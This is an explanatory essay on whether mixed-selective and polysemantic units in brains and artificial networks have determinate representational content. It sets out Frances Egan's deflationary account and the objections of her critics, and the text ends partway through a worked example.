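# Representational content as an explanatory gloss: what deflationary accounts say about mixed-selective units

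## Representation, and units that respond to several things at once

A representation, such as a map, a sentence or a dial, stands for something else and can be accurate or inaccurate about it. Neuroscientists commonly describe brain activity this way, saying, for example, that one cell represents an edge at a certain angle and another represents the animal's position in a room. Researchers who study artificial neural networks talk the same way about units, the simple elements inside a network that add up incoming signals and pass on a result.

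Such descriptions work best when a cell or unit responds to one kind of thing. Many respond to several unrelated things, or only to certain combinations, which makes it unclear what each one represents. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a fact about what such a unit represents. Deflationary accounts, most notably Frances Egan's, hold that a unit's causal and mathematical role is a matter of fact, but that the content scientists ascribe to it is an informal gloss, chosen partly to suit what they want to explain. Realists about content reply that something in nature determines what a state represents, regardless of what anyone wants to explain.

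### Vehicle, content and misrepresentation

*Neural Representations Without Original Content* (Hacohen and Vishne, 2024) uses a car's fuel gauge as an everyday example of representation. The needle's position is the vehicle, the physical state that carries a content and produces the effects, such as sending the driver to a petrol station. The content is what that position represents, say that the tank is half full. Content determines when the gauge is accurate and when it is mistaken. If the float in the tank sticks, the needle may point to half while the tank is empty, and the gauge then misrepresents the fuel level. The needle still sits where the current puts it, and its position is wrong only because it represents the tank as half full.

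Smoke in a forest means fire in the sense that where there is smoke, there is or was a fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that this kind of meaning leaves no room for falsehood, whereas a thought can be meaningful and false. A theory of representation therefore needs more than a reliable link between a state and its cause. Hacohen and Vishne report near-universal agreement that a state must correspond in some objective way to what it represents (they speak of "tracking"), and that this correspondence alone is not enough.

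Correlation is not enough for representation. A fuel gauge's needle position also correlates with the car's weight and the distance driven since the last fill, but nobody takes it to represent either. We can easily choose fuel over these because people built the gauge to show fuel and read it that way. A neuron has no designer or printed scale, so we cannot choose the same way. Some philosophers hold that nature provides a substitute, such as the neuron's biological or learned function (a view called teleosemantics). Others hold that the scientist's purposes partly determine what the neuron represents, much as the driver's do for the gauge.

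### Pure and mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists call a cell selective for a variable when its activity changes with that variable. Take two variables that can only be present or absent: X, a particular cue on a screen, and Y, a particular context that an earlier signal has set. Each has the value 1 when present and 0 when absent. The cell's firing rate above its resting level is then

r = aX + bY + cXY

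Here a is what the cue adds by itself, and b is what the context adds by itself. The product XY equals 1 only when both are present, so c is what the pair adds or removes beyond the sum of the two separate effects. The resting rate and these three coefficients can describe any pattern of average responses across the four conditions.

| Kind of selectivity | Coefficients | X alone | Y alone | Both |
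|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure, for X | a ≠ 0; b and c vanish | a | 0 | a |
| Linear mixed | a and b ≠ 0; c vanishes | a | b | a + b |
| Nonlinear mixed | c ≠ 0; a or b may vanish | a | b | a + b + c |

The definitions in current use are equivalent. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, count a cell as mixed if several statistically independent variables consistently modulate its activity. Independence matters because, if the cue never appeared without the context, no experiment could show which of them drove the cell. The mixing is linear if a weighted sum of the responses to each variable reproduces the activity. Their example is a cell that responds to both written and spoken praise. The mixing is nonlinear if no weighted sum reproduces the activity. The same test applies to graded variables, whose interaction need not be a simple product.

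A firing threshold is enough to produce nonlinear mixing. Suppose that one input cell fires for the cue and another for the context, and that each sends 6 units of current to a third cell, which fires only when its total input passes 10. The third cell stays silent when only one input is active, but fires when both are, because together they deliver 12 units. Both a and b are then zero, and c accounts for the whole response. If the same cell worked in a range where its output was proportional to its input, its response to the cue and context together would be the sum of its responses to each alone, and its selectivity would be linear.

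Textbook accounts of the brain long favoured pure selectivity, largely because David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered cells in the visual cortex that respond to single simple features. Tye and colleagues now regard pure selectivity as the exception in the cortex, found mainly where sensory signals come in and motor commands go out. This change of view met resistance, and a critic at a major meeting accused one of them of "turning cortex into a bowl of porridge". *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, a study of monkeys comparing quantities, still found purely selective cells, some for number and some for the decision, alongside cells that combined the two. It is less clear how common strictly linear mixing is. Tye and colleagues treat it as a normal product of abstraction, while *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level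 approaches* describes it as marginal in actual recordings.

The same review credits the term "mixed selectivity" to Mattia Rigotti and colleagues, who studied the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is important for flexible behaviour. In their 2013 experiment, two monkeys saw two objects, one after the other, and had to remember them and their order. After a delay, they took one of two tests. In the recognition test, the monkey saw a second sequence and released a bar if the sequence matched the first. In the recall test, the monkey saw three objects together and had to look at the two original ones in the right order. Four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two kinds of test make 24 conditions. Each kind of test came in long blocks, so a monkey could know which kind to expect.

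The researchers analysed 237 neurons and found that a large proportion showed nonlinear mixed selectivity. One cell responded to a certain object when it came first, and more strongly in recognition blocks than in recall blocks, so both a and c in the formula differ from zero. Another responded mostly when either of two objects came second, but only in recall blocks and only after one particular first object.

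When the monkeys made mistakes on recall trials, a simple classifier could still read the identity of both objects from the neural activity as accurately as on correct trials. But the dimensionality of the activity, meaning the number of independent coordinates needed to place the patterns for the different conditions, had collapsed. When the researchers subtracted the linear part of each cell's response, which a weighted sum explains, the difference in dimensionality between correct and mistaken trials remained. When they subtracted the nonlinear part instead, the difference became negligible. The result is a correlation, since the researchers only recorded activity, and it rests on the 121 cells with enough error trials. It still makes it hard to dismiss the mixing as noise around some simpler preference.

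A later study, *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, found something similar in mice. To get a reward, a mouse had to turn in a direction that depended on the combination of a sample cue and a test cue. Cells in the retrosplenial cortex carried 86% less information about that combination on error trials than on correct ones. The drop was smaller in the primary visual cortex.

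### Conjunctive and polysemantic units

A conjunctive unit responds only, or mainly, to a combination of conditions. The threshold cell above is a clear example, and the second monkey cell comes close. Some neuroscientists use "conjunctive coding" for all nonlinear mixed selectivity, but the narrower sense is worth keeping because nonlinear mixing also includes units that respond as strongly to either condition alone as to both. If a and b in the formula are both 10 and c is −10, the unit responds with 10 to X, to Y and to both together, so it acts as a detector of "X or Y".

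Some units in artificial networks respond to any of several things, and researchers call them polysemantic if those things seem unrelated. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines a polysemantic neuron as one that fires for many unrelated features. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) lists examples from an image network: one unit responds to mountains and to highways, another to dining rooms and to fire escapes, among other things. A polysemantic unit needs only one item from its list to respond, whereas a conjunctive unit stays silent, or nearly so, when half of its combination is missing.

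Writers on AI sometimes treat "polysemantic" and "mixed-selective" as synonyms, and the *Polytope Lens* paper says that neuroscience usually calls polysemanticity "mixed selectivity". *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) more cautiously calls the two notions similar. This caution seems right, because a unit that fires only for one cue in one context has mixed selectivity but does not respond to several unrelated things.

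Whether a unit counts as polysemantic also depends on which concepts count as "unrelated". *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* describes another unit whose best short description is "indoor greenhouse, or greenhouse, or vegetable garden". That is a list joined by "or", like mountains and highways, yet this unit is labelled "plants" rather than "polysemantic" because people already have an idea that covers the items. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, acknowledge this role of human judgement when they write of concepts that appear unrelated from a human perspective. Their own definition adds a causal test. It requires that the unit be strongly active for two distinct concepts, and that changing its activity affect the model's behaviour in connection with both. Experiments can test the causal half of that definition, but whether two concepts are distinct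 is harder to settle that way.

A popular explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. A feature is a property such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Superposition is possible if each feature corresponds to a pattern of activity spread over many units, or a direction in the space of possible activity, and these directions overlap. A unit that takes part in several patterns will then respond to several features. The overlap also causes interference, because whatever reads off one feature picks up traces of others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that this interference can be tolerable when any given feature is rarely present, since overlapping features are then seldom present together. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues,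 2022) notes that units also become polysemantic without superposition, when the feature directions do not overlap at all but lie at an angle to the individual units. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and that finding polysemantic neurons does not establish it.

### The disjunction problem

Whatever produces such units, they revive an old difficulty about content, which the Stanford Encyclopedia entry traces to Jerry Fodor's 1984 paper "Semantics, Wisconsin Style". Suppose a mental state represents whatever causes it, and dogs cause a certain state in someone. One evening, in dim light, a fox causes it. We would naturally say the person has mistaken the fox for a dog. But the fox caused the state just as the dogs did, so the theory equally supports saying that the state represents "dog or fox" and that the person made no mistake.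 The same problem arises whenever both X and Y cause a state, since it could represent X and misrepresent when Y causes it, or represent "X or Y" and never misrepresent. The second interpretation is always available, because one can add any apparently mistaken cause to the list. A theory that always chooses it leaves no room for error, and so cannot distinguish a thought from a natural sign such as smoke, which cannot misrepresent.

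One reply appeals to normal conditions. In good light, at a reasonable distance and with nothing in the way, people do not confuse foxes with dogs, so only dogs count towards the content. But even in this simple case, the image of a dog on the retina causes the state under normal conditions as reliably as the dog does, and the reply gives no reason to prefer the dog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed solution among the alternatives either. Still, the theorist can appeal to the fact that, in Fodor's example, dogs usually cause the state and a fox does so only by accident.

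Mixed units remove that advantage. The mountain-and-highway unit in the image network responds to a sharp photograph of a highway in full daylight. The conditions are nearly ideal, and the highway is no more an accidental trigger than the mountain. We could say that the unit represents mountains and is regularly wrong about highways, or the reverse, or that it represents "mountain or highway" and is right both times. The unit might also be responding to a hidden common property, perhaps some shape for which people have no word, and this is hard to rule out in a trained image network. There is less reason to suspect such a property in simplified models. Scherlis and colleagues consider inputs that are independent random variables and do not interact in the process that generates the data, and they think that a unit combining those inputs can be called polysemantic with confidence.

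In linear mixed cells, the problem comes in degrees. A moderate firing rate may come from a strong X, a strong Y or a little of each, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which. Conjunctive cells can be ambiguous too, even though "X and Y together" is a single content that leaves room for error: if the threshold slips and the cell fires for the cue alone, it has misfired. In the task that Tye and colleagues use as their illustration, the context determines which cue earns the reward, so a cell that fires for the rewarded cue in its proper context also fires just when choosing that cue will be rewarded. "This cue in this context" and "reward for choosing this" therefore fit its activity equally well. Fodor's fox was only an occasional cause of error, but if pure selectivity is the exception across much of the cortex, this kind of ambiguity is normal for cortical cells.

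Does such a unit represent one of its causes, all of them, or nothing definite until someone has a purpose in describing it? Does it represent anything at all, given that responding to something is not enough to represent it? William Ramsey's job description challenge is the demand that a theory specify what a state does that makes it a representation and not merely a cause. And if scientists' purposes help determine what a unit represents, what does that imply for the claims researchers now make about the beliefs and goals of AI models based on their internal activity?

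## Egan's division between computational theory and gloss

Frances Egan, a philosopher at Rutgers University, separates what a state does from what it is about. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, she is a realist about vehicles, the brain states that play causal roles. She holds that they are as real as genes, which biologists also identify by what they do, ignoring much of their chemistry. She is a pragmatist about content, and thinks a complete explanation of how the brain performs a task need not mention the edges or flies that its states supposedly represent.

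### The adder

Egan's usual example is a machine that adds two numbers. Suppose the machine is a circuit that takes in two voltages and puts out a third equal to their sum. No real circuit delivers exactly 2 volts, so an engineer treats all voltages close to 2 as one state. These states are the vehicles, and the engineer then assigns a number to each.

| Level | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 2 and 3 | 5 |
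| Vehicles | s₁ and s₂ | s₃ |
| Physical states | 2.04 V and 2.97 V | 5.01 V |

The realization function, f_R, connects the physical states with the vehicles. The interpretation function, f_I, connects the vehicles with the numbers. The machine adds if these two mappings line up causes with sums. Whenever it goes into the states that stand for n and m, this must cause it to go into the state that stands for n + m:

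f_I(s₃) = f_I(s₁) + f_I(s₂)

The circuit responds to voltages and never to numbers, and it would behave in exactly the same way if nobody had assigned it any.

Egan thinks the same description fits a brain, even though no engineer designed it. Populations of firing neurons replace the voltages, and f_R groups their states by the role each plays in the capacity under study. The vehicles need not resemble words or symbols. Egan writes that a pattern of activity across the hidden units of an artificial network (those between its input and its output) counts as a vehicle if it plays a causal role in the capacity and the theorist assigns it a content.

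### The theory proper and Marr's edge detector

Egan's name for the explanation itself is the "theory proper". For a capacity such as seeing, it specifies:

- the mathematical function that the mechanism computes;
- the algorithm by which the mechanism computes it;
- the structures that the algorithm works on and the processes that change them, along with the neurons that realise both once somebody has found them;
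- the ecological component, meaning facts about which internal states reliably go with which features of the animal's normal surroundings.

Together, she holds, these are enough to explain why the animal succeeds at the task and why it sometimes fails.

Egan's *How to think about mental content* (2013) applies the division to David Marr's 1982 theory of early vision. Marr described a filter that takes in the light intensity at each point of the retinal image and outputs a measure of how the intensity changes across the image. Mathematically, the filter computes ∇²G ∗ I, the convolution of the image I with the Laplacian of a Gaussian. The Gaussian G blurs the image by averaging each point with its neighbours, which reduces noise. The Laplacian ∇² then measures how quickly the slope of the intensity changes.

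One row of an already blurred image shows why this is useful. Suppose the intensities are 10, 10, 12, 18, 20 and 20. The steps between neighbours are 0, 2, 6, 2 and 0, and the changes from each step to the next are 2, 4, −4 and −2. The sign flips between 4 and −4, where the intensity makes its largest jump, from 12 to 18. Marr's model detects edges by finding these sign changes, called zero-crossings.

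So far the description has mentioned only numbers. The inputs represent the values in an array, and the outputs represent the values of a function of that array. Egan calls this mathematical content. It does not depend on where the filter is, so the filter would compute the same function in a brain kept alive in a vat, or in an auditory system, where it would smooth a different signal. Egan's other main example comes from Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise's theory of reaching, in which the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's to get the movement it needs. She points out that a sailor who knows where his ship and a buried treasure are relative to his home port could plot his course by the same subtraction.

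To explain how anyone sees, the theory needs its ecological component as well as the mathematics. In our world, sharp changes of intensity that coincide at several scales of blurring usually come from the boundaries of objects, or from changes in the surface or the lighting. A creature whose filter finds such changes therefore has a good guide to where things are. A shorter way to say this is that the inputs represent light intensities and a structure built from the zero-crossings represents an edge. "Light intensity" and "edge" are cognitive contents, and for Egan they belong to a gloss on the theory.

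### What a gloss is for

Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* uses "gloss" to mean simply an informal characterisation. Marr set out to explain how we see what is where, but his answer is about Laplacians and zero-crossings. We need a gloss, such as saying that a certain structure represents an edge, to show how this answers his question. Egan calls such talk the "connective tissue" between the mechanism and the capacity.

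A gloss also helps theorists and their students keep track of what is happening at each stage of a long process, and theorists may choose a content for convenience. In Marr's theory, for example, changes in depth, surface orientation, lighting or reflectance can all cause the structure he labels EDGE. Egan notes that a theorist who finds this list too untidy may say instead that the structure represents a discontinuity in the image.

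Sometimes the gloss comes before the theory. A researcher who does not yet know how a mechanism works may call some undiscovered structure an edge representation, or name a capacity "shape from shading", and use that content as a placeholder to guide the search for whatever fits the description.

Glosses also let us classify a mechanism's runs as accurate or mistaken. In poor light, a shadow may cause the structure that edges normally cause. The filter still computes its usual function, so it has made no mathematical error. We count the run as a mistake because we are asking how the animal sees objects, and the computation did not help it do so. According to Egan, a state is accurate or mistaken only relative to such a task.

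Egan still limits which contents a theorist can assign. For Egan, one could justifiably interpret a system's states as share prices only if they tracked the market, which would require some causal connection to it. She also requires that the system use the states in a way that serves the capacity in question. The facts about correlation and use narrow the candidates, and theorists choose among the rest according to their purposes.

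### The three claims of the 2025 book

Egan (2026), in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, reduces her book *Deflating Mental Representation* to three claims:

1. Treating a state as a representation does not presuppose a special relation between the state and what it is about.
2. Content is not essential to a mental state. The same kind of state might have had another content, or none.
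3. People always ascribe content for pragmatic reasons, to characterise features of the mind that are not themselves about anything.

The first claim allows for ordinary relations, such as causal connections, between Paris and the state of someone thinking about Paris. These may be good reasons for saying that the state represents Paris, but Egan denies that any of them is a representation relation, one that would give the state its content without an interpreter.

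Egan had earlier supported the second claim with a fable. A mechanism called Visua computes depth from the differences between the images in the two eyes, and its states correlate with the edges of objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of a physical duplicate of Visua correlate with shadows, and tracking shadows helps the creatures there see. Both mechanisms compute the same functions, using the same algorithm and neural hardware. A textbook writer on Earth would say that Visua represents edges, while one on the other planet would say that its twin represents shadows. When a publisher wants one book for both markets, the author invents the content "edgedow" to cover both. The book sells badly because readers on each planet need an appendix to learn how they see. The natural facts support "edgedow" as well as they support "edge", and Egan concludes that "edge"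 is better only for a local audience with local questions.

### Fictionalism, interpretivism and deflationary realism

Egan's view can look like fictionalism, which Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, describes as treating talk of mental representation as a convenient fiction, comparable to describing subatomic particles as tiny planets. Egan rejects the label because fictional things cannot cause anything, whereas the states she calls representations do. This distinguishes her from someone who thinks the representations themselves are made up, but less clearly from someone who accepts the vehicles and calls only their contents fictional. The remaining difference is that this second fictionalist would consider "this state represents a fly" strictly false, while Egan considers it justified, for certain purposes, by real facts about the frog and its surroundings.

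Daniel Dennett's interpretivism is also close to Egan's view. For Dennett, roughly, to have a belief is to behave in ways that others can reliably predict by treating one as a rational agent who has that belief. Egan agrees that content depends on interpretation, but holds that the states and their causal roles would exist without any interpreter. Her claim is about particular inner states as well as the pattern of behaviour they produce.

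Noam Chomsky goes further than Egan, arguing that content has no place in the theory of vision and that phrases such as "representing an edge" are loose talk. Egan thinks he is right about ordinary content but overlooks the purpose of such talk, which is to connect the theory to seeing. Without that connection, the theory would not answer the question of how people see.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo defends what he calls deflationary realism, a position closer to realism than Egan's. On his view, we first understand representation from public cases such as maps and sentences, and cognitive scientists extend that model to the brain. The model is an idealisation, so it fits the brain imperfectly, much as a frictionless plane fits a real table. He thinks realism can accommodate such mismatches, including indeterminate content. He and Egan agree that talk of representation is a way of modelling the mind,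 but they disagree about whether a model that fits this imperfectly can still be interpreted in a realist way.

### The argument from indeterminacy

Egan's main argument for putting cognitive content in the gloss uses the example of a frog. The frog shoots out its tongue at any small dark thing that moves through its field of view, which in a pond is usually a fly. Some state in its visual system triggers the strike. Philosophers have proposed at least three contents for that state, which differ on when the state is accurate. Each of the three objects in the table is small, dark and moving.

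| Proposed content | A fly | A lead pellet | An edible beetle | What a theorist might be explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | accurate | mistaken | mistaken | the frog's role in its environmental niche |
| Frog food | accurate | mistaken | accurate | how the process helps the frog survive |
| Small dark moving thing | accurate | accurate | accurate | how the prey-catching mechanism works |

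The argument then runs as follows:

1. A state with content must have determinate accuracy conditions, since otherwise there would be no fact about when it misrepresents.
2. Natural relations between the state and the world do not, by themselves, supply determinate accuracy conditions.
3. Explanatory interests do.
4. So content belongs to the gloss and not to the theory proper.

Most of the dispute concerns the claim about natural relations. Egan considers several candidates. Causal relations don't determine what the frog's state represents, just as they didn't decide between the dog and its image on the retina. If a state represents what it has the evolutionary function of indicating, its content depends on what that function is, and defenders of this approach have at various times proposed all three contents in the table. Structural resemblance, like that between a map and a town, doesn't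 single out one content because the frog's states resemble too many things in this way. Even if everyone agreed on "fly", there would still be the puzzle, which Egan takes from W. V. O. Quine, that a detector of undetached fly parts or of momentary stages of flies would feed the frog just as well. A philosopher who wants a purely natural account of content cannot choose the answer that gives the better explanation, because that would bring human interests back in.

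Egan thinks the problem goes away once we let researchers' interests help determine what content they ascribe. Someone studying the frog's place in the pond will say "fly", and someone studying its retina will say "small dark moving thing". Scientists don't ascribe content about fly stages because they write in ordinary language, which has a word for flies but none for their momentary stages.

The conclusion does not follow from the other three steps alone. If interests help to fix content, one might equally infer that cognitive science contains some interest-dependent facts and keep content in the theory. Egan concludes that content is a gloss by adding that the theory proper already explains the frog's success without it. The filter-like computation in the eye, the connection to the tongue and the fact that small dark moving things near frogs are usually edible explain why the frog gets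 fed. Whether that explanation is complete is a separate question from whether content is determinate.

Orlandi sides with William Ramsey and replies that our inability to specify exactly what an animal's neurons represent does not show that they represent nothing, or that their content depends entirely on our interests. How the mechanism works, the system it belongs to and its environment make some contents much more plausible than others.

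Part of this reply does not count against Egan, who agrees that natural facts rule out most contents and says only that interests select among the rest. She is not appealing to ignorance either, since on her view a person could know everything about the frog's retina, evolution and pond and still find nothing there that favours "fly" over "frog food". But Orlandi's reply does expose a gap, because even if existing theories have failed to find a natural fact that fixes content, there may still be one. Egan accepts that philosophers could keep looking, but she answers that a relation complicated enough to give the right verdict in every case would leave us wondering why that particular relation should determine meaning. This gives some reason to doubt the project but does not show that it must fail.

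A realist could also reject the demand for complete determinacy. Perhaps the content of the frog's state is unsettled between "fly" and "frog food" but definitely excludes lead pellets. The state would then be mistaken about some things and neither right nor wrong about others. This would give up Egan's first premise but keep the view that content is natural, so the realist would still have to find natural facts that exclude at least the pellets.

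Nicholas Shea, a realist who ties content to causal explanation, replies more generally that every science appeals to causal explanation, so representation is no more interest-relative than the properties other sciences study. Egan objects that Shea's theory requires a choice among many objective relations and that this choice reflects the theorist's interests.

Egan's theory proper faces a similar difficulty. In the discussion under the precis of her book, a reader asked how a theorist could select the relevant correlations for the ecological component without already interpreting the frog's states. Egan conceded that "explanatory relevance is, in part, a pragmatic notion". She then needs to explain why choosing a content to suit our interests makes content a mere gloss, if choosing correlations that way is harmless. She could reply that the frog's state correlates with flies, food and small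 dark moving things all at once, so mentioning one correlation does not make the others false. The three contents, by contrast, give conflicting verdicts on the pellet, and a realist has to say which verdict is correct or why there need not be a single correct one.

### Is content essential, and essential to what?

Orlandi also thinks that the book's second claim, that the same kind of state could have had a different content, begs the question because it assumes that we should sort states without regard to content. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or as a tyre gauge. Orlandi holds that what a state represents, and what it is designed to represent within its system, matters in the same way when we decide whether states in the eye and the ear are the same kind.

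Egan grants part of this in a footnote, where she says that a property is essential only relative to a way of sorting things. Visua and its twin are alike if we sort by computation, but different if we sort by what they help a creature detect. Her claim is therefore that computational scientists sort mechanisms by the function each one computes. The fable cannot establish this, because it stipulates which features the two mechanisms share. Evidence that scientists do sort this way would support her claim.

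Critics have disputed Egan's account of scientific practice. In *Defending Representation Realism*, Ramsey (2021) argues that deflationary views either misdescribe that practice or collapse into realism or the rejection of representation altogether. William Bechtel uses the example of place cells, cells in a rat's hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular location. He says that much of the research aims to find out which neural processes carry content and what content they carry. Egan replies that the achievement was finding out what makes the cells fire and how they influence the rat's movements. She thinks it is convenient to add that the cells represent the location, but that this contributes nothing to the theory.

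Michael Rescorla argues the point from Bayesian theories of perception, which describe the brain as estimating the shapes of distant objects from uncertain evidence. Their generalisations mention those shapes, so he concludes that content is central to them. Egan considers these theories unfinished because they do not yet specify which inner states carry out the estimating, and without vehicles there is nothing to be a representation. That seems fair for theories that specify no mechanism, but it postpones the disagreement. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* instead offers principles for identifying particular studies in which content contributes to the explanation. Such cases would count against Egan's third claim, that the ascription of content is always pragmatically motivated. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, raise the prior question of whether realism about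 vehicles is compatible with pragmatism about content.

### Matthen's objection

Mohan Matthen thinks that cognitive content explains what creatures do, and that Egan's account leaves out this explanatory role. In *Representationalism Defended* (2014), comments first delivered at a 2012 colloquium, he gives the example of seeing a sphere. A sphere normally produces a certain visual state, C, which a lighting effect can also produce. People who reach for an object that produces C cup their hands, and if they see it on a slope they expect it to roll. Matthen supposes that children everywhere come to respond this way, even without much experience of spheres. He concludes that people innately take whatever produces C to be a sphere, and that this explains the cupped hands and the expectation.

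Egan treats the link between C and spheres only as a fact about the environment, which explains why cupping one's hands usually works. Matthen wants the link to explain why people cup their hands in the first place. He regards the boundary around the "theory proper" as artificial, because scientists who study perception want to understand animals in their surroundings. He suggests that the computation explains how we identify spheres, and that the usefulness of detecting spheres explains why we have that computation.

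*Explaining representation* (Egan 2014) answers a later published version of his critique. Egan agrees that a theory of vision must include facts about the environment, but sees no argument for including them in the description of the mechanism itself. She also holds that a computational theory doesn't have to answer every question about a capacity. Why humans have one motor system and not another is a question about evolution, and biologists can explain why some animals have compound eyes without mentioning representation.

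This deals better with the evolutionary question than with the cupped hands. Egan could say of the cupped hands that C causes the cupping through the motor system, whether C comes from a sphere or a trick of the light, and that evolution or development produced the connection because C usually comes from spheres. No step in this explanation requires that C mean "sphere". Matthen could point out that C leads to several responses, including cupping and the expectation of rolling, and that all of them suit spheres. A list of the separate causal connections would miss this. But Egan can allow that "sphere" summarises those connections well, since summarising them is one purpose of a gloss. They disagree about whether a summary explains the responses by showing why they belong together.

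### Does mathematical content deserve the name?

If cognitive content is only a gloss, mathematical content has to play a larger role in the theory. In 2013 Egan held that computational states have their mathematical content essentially, because to describe a mechanism as computing a function is to treat its inputs and outputs as representing numbers. She therefore argued, against Chomsky, that the theory does contain representations of something.

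Yet the frog's problem seems to return. Facchin (2022) argues in *Troubles with mathematical contents* that mathematical contents are neither determinate nor natural in the way that theories of content require. Egan had already conceded the second point, since she doubted that any natural relation could tie a neural state to just one number. Matthen is more hopeful. Some cells in the retina fire faster than usual when a bright edge lies on one side of their receptive field, and slower when it lies on the other. He defines a function whose value is 1 in the first case, −1 in the second and 0 otherwise, and notes that an experimenter could check whether a cell follows it. That would show that the cell computes the function, but not obviously that its firing is about the number 1.

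Orlandi questions the word "content". Egan compares computational description to measurement in her book. When we say that a stone has a mass of seven grams, we use the number seven to represent the mass, but nobody thinks the stone represents seven. Orlandi finds little explanatory value in saying that the visual system represents numbers if this means only that a mapping exists. The comparison also seems to reverse the direction of representation, since the number stands for the mass, whereas a state with content is supposed to stand for something else. Egan now says there is "little point in asking" whether neural structures really represent specific vectors. The mapping is justified because it captures the causal organisation behind the capacity.

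Oron Shagrir doubts that it can do this without help from cognitive content. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, a commentary in a 2026 symposium on the book, he considers an electronic gate S with two inputs and one output, whose voltage is high if at least one input is high.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Counting high as 1 | Counting low as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
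| high | low | high | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| low | high | high | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The gate computes OR if high voltage counts as 1, and AND if low voltage counts as 1. Shagrir connects it to a robot arm with pressure sensors on its left and right sides. In one arrangement, pressure produces a high voltage and the arm moves when either sensor detects pressure, so we would explain the movement by saying that the gate computes OR. In the other, pressure produces a low voltage and the arm moves only when both sensors detect it, so we would say that the gate computes AND. Shagrir suggests that the difference depends on which voltage represents pressure and which represents its absence. If so, cognitive content helps determine which function the gate computes. Since Egan treats cognitive content as a gloss, the computation would be partly a gloss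 too.

Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the difference between the arrangements is causal. They send different voltages to S, and its internal organisation determines how it responds to each. These facts may support saying that the voltages represent pressure, but the voltages and the wiring are enough to explain the movement. She says that specifying what S does at each voltage leaves nothing about its computation indeterminate.

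She seems right that the wiring explains the arm's behaviour without appeal to meaning. Her last claim is harder to accept, because the first three columns of the table fully specify the voltages, and that specification fits both OR and AND. We can choose between them by looking at how S connects to the sensors and the arm, and those connections are causal facts. But then the function S computes depends on the system around it, which is hard to reconcile with Egan's earlier claim that Marr's filter would compute the same function anywhere, inside a brain or outside one.

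*Author's Reply to Frances Egan* argues that Marr's function is too idealised to support realism about mathematical content, or even about vehicles. The Laplacian of a Gaussian assumes infinite precision, but real neurons are irregular. Egan had replied to a similar objection from Matthen by pointing out that pocket calculators are noisy too. Every physical system computes a function only under some idealisation, and we still usually accept that calculators can add.

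Egan could stop calling mathematical content "content" and keep much of her theory, including the causal organisation and the functions that scientists use to describe it. But she would lose her reply to Chomsky, since the theory proper would no longer contain representations of anything. If she also dropped the interpretation function, she could still describe what Shagrir's gate does at each voltage, but she could not claim that it computes OR in one arm and AND in the other.

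## What the deflationary account says about a mixed-selective unit

Egan explains her account with adders, edge detectors and frogs, but does not apply it to mixed-selective units. We can apply it to a small invented unit, but this extrapolates from her view, and she might not accept every step.

### One unit with two possible readers

Suppose an animal looks at one object at a time. Let X be 1 if the object is red and Y be 1 if it is moving left. A unit in the animal's visual system responds with

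r = 5X + 5Y

This is linear mixed selectivity because the two effects add up. The unit sends its output to one other unit, its reader, which has no other input and switches on when r exceeds a threshold. The table compares thresholds of 7.5 and 2.5.

| Object | r | Reader with threshold 7.5 | Reader with threshold 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither red nor moving left | 0 | off | off |
| red only | 5 | off | on |
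| moving left only | 5 | off | on |
| red and moving left | 10 | on | on |

With the high threshold, the reader switches on only for objects that are both red and moving left, while with the low threshold it switches on for any object that is red or moving left. This difference might suggest that the unit represents "red and moving left" in one animal and "red or moving left" in the other.

For Egan, the explanation is complete before anyone draws that conclusion. The unit multiplies each of two incoming signals by 5 and adds the results, whichever reader we attach. The theory proper also covers the readers, each of which switches from off to on at its own threshold. We can therefore predict what either reader will do in all four conditions without deciding what an output of 5 means.

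The sum is what Egan calls environment-neutral, like the function of Marr's filter. Strictly speaking, the unit computes r = 5x₁ + 5x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the signals that reach it. x₁ is normally 1 when the object is red, but this is a fact about the animal in its usual surroundings, so it belongs to the ecological component.

This separates two kinds of error. If a red lamp shines on a white object, x₁ is 1 and the unit correctly adds 5, although the object is not red. If the unit outputs 5 when both signals are 0, it fails to compute its function, and Egan would say that it misrepresents the function's value.

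Shagrir gives a reason to doubt that the unit's mathematical description is the same in both animals. He points out that theorists can group a system's physical states in different ways, and each grouping produces different vehicles. Outputs of 5 and 10 have the same effect when the threshold is low, and outputs of 0 and 5 have the same effect when it is high. A theorist who groups states by their role, as Egan does, may therefore describe the unit as computing OR in one animal and AND in the other.

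Egan could keep all three output levels in both descriptions, because the sum and the threshold together imply the coarser grouping. The threshold is also a causal fact, like the voltages she appeals to in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*. But she would have to count 5 and 10 as different vehicles in an animal where nothing downstream distinguishes them.

### How often is the unit wrong?

If each property occurs on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, a million inputs will include, on average, 100 objects with both properties, 9,900 that are only red and 9,900 that are only moving left. The unit is active (r > 0) for all 19,900 of these, or 1.99% of inputs. Every activation can then be treated as having the content that a gloss assigns, and counted as a mistake if the object does not fit that content.

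| Gloss on any activation | Accurate | Mistaken | Share mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 10,000 | 9,900 | 49.7% |
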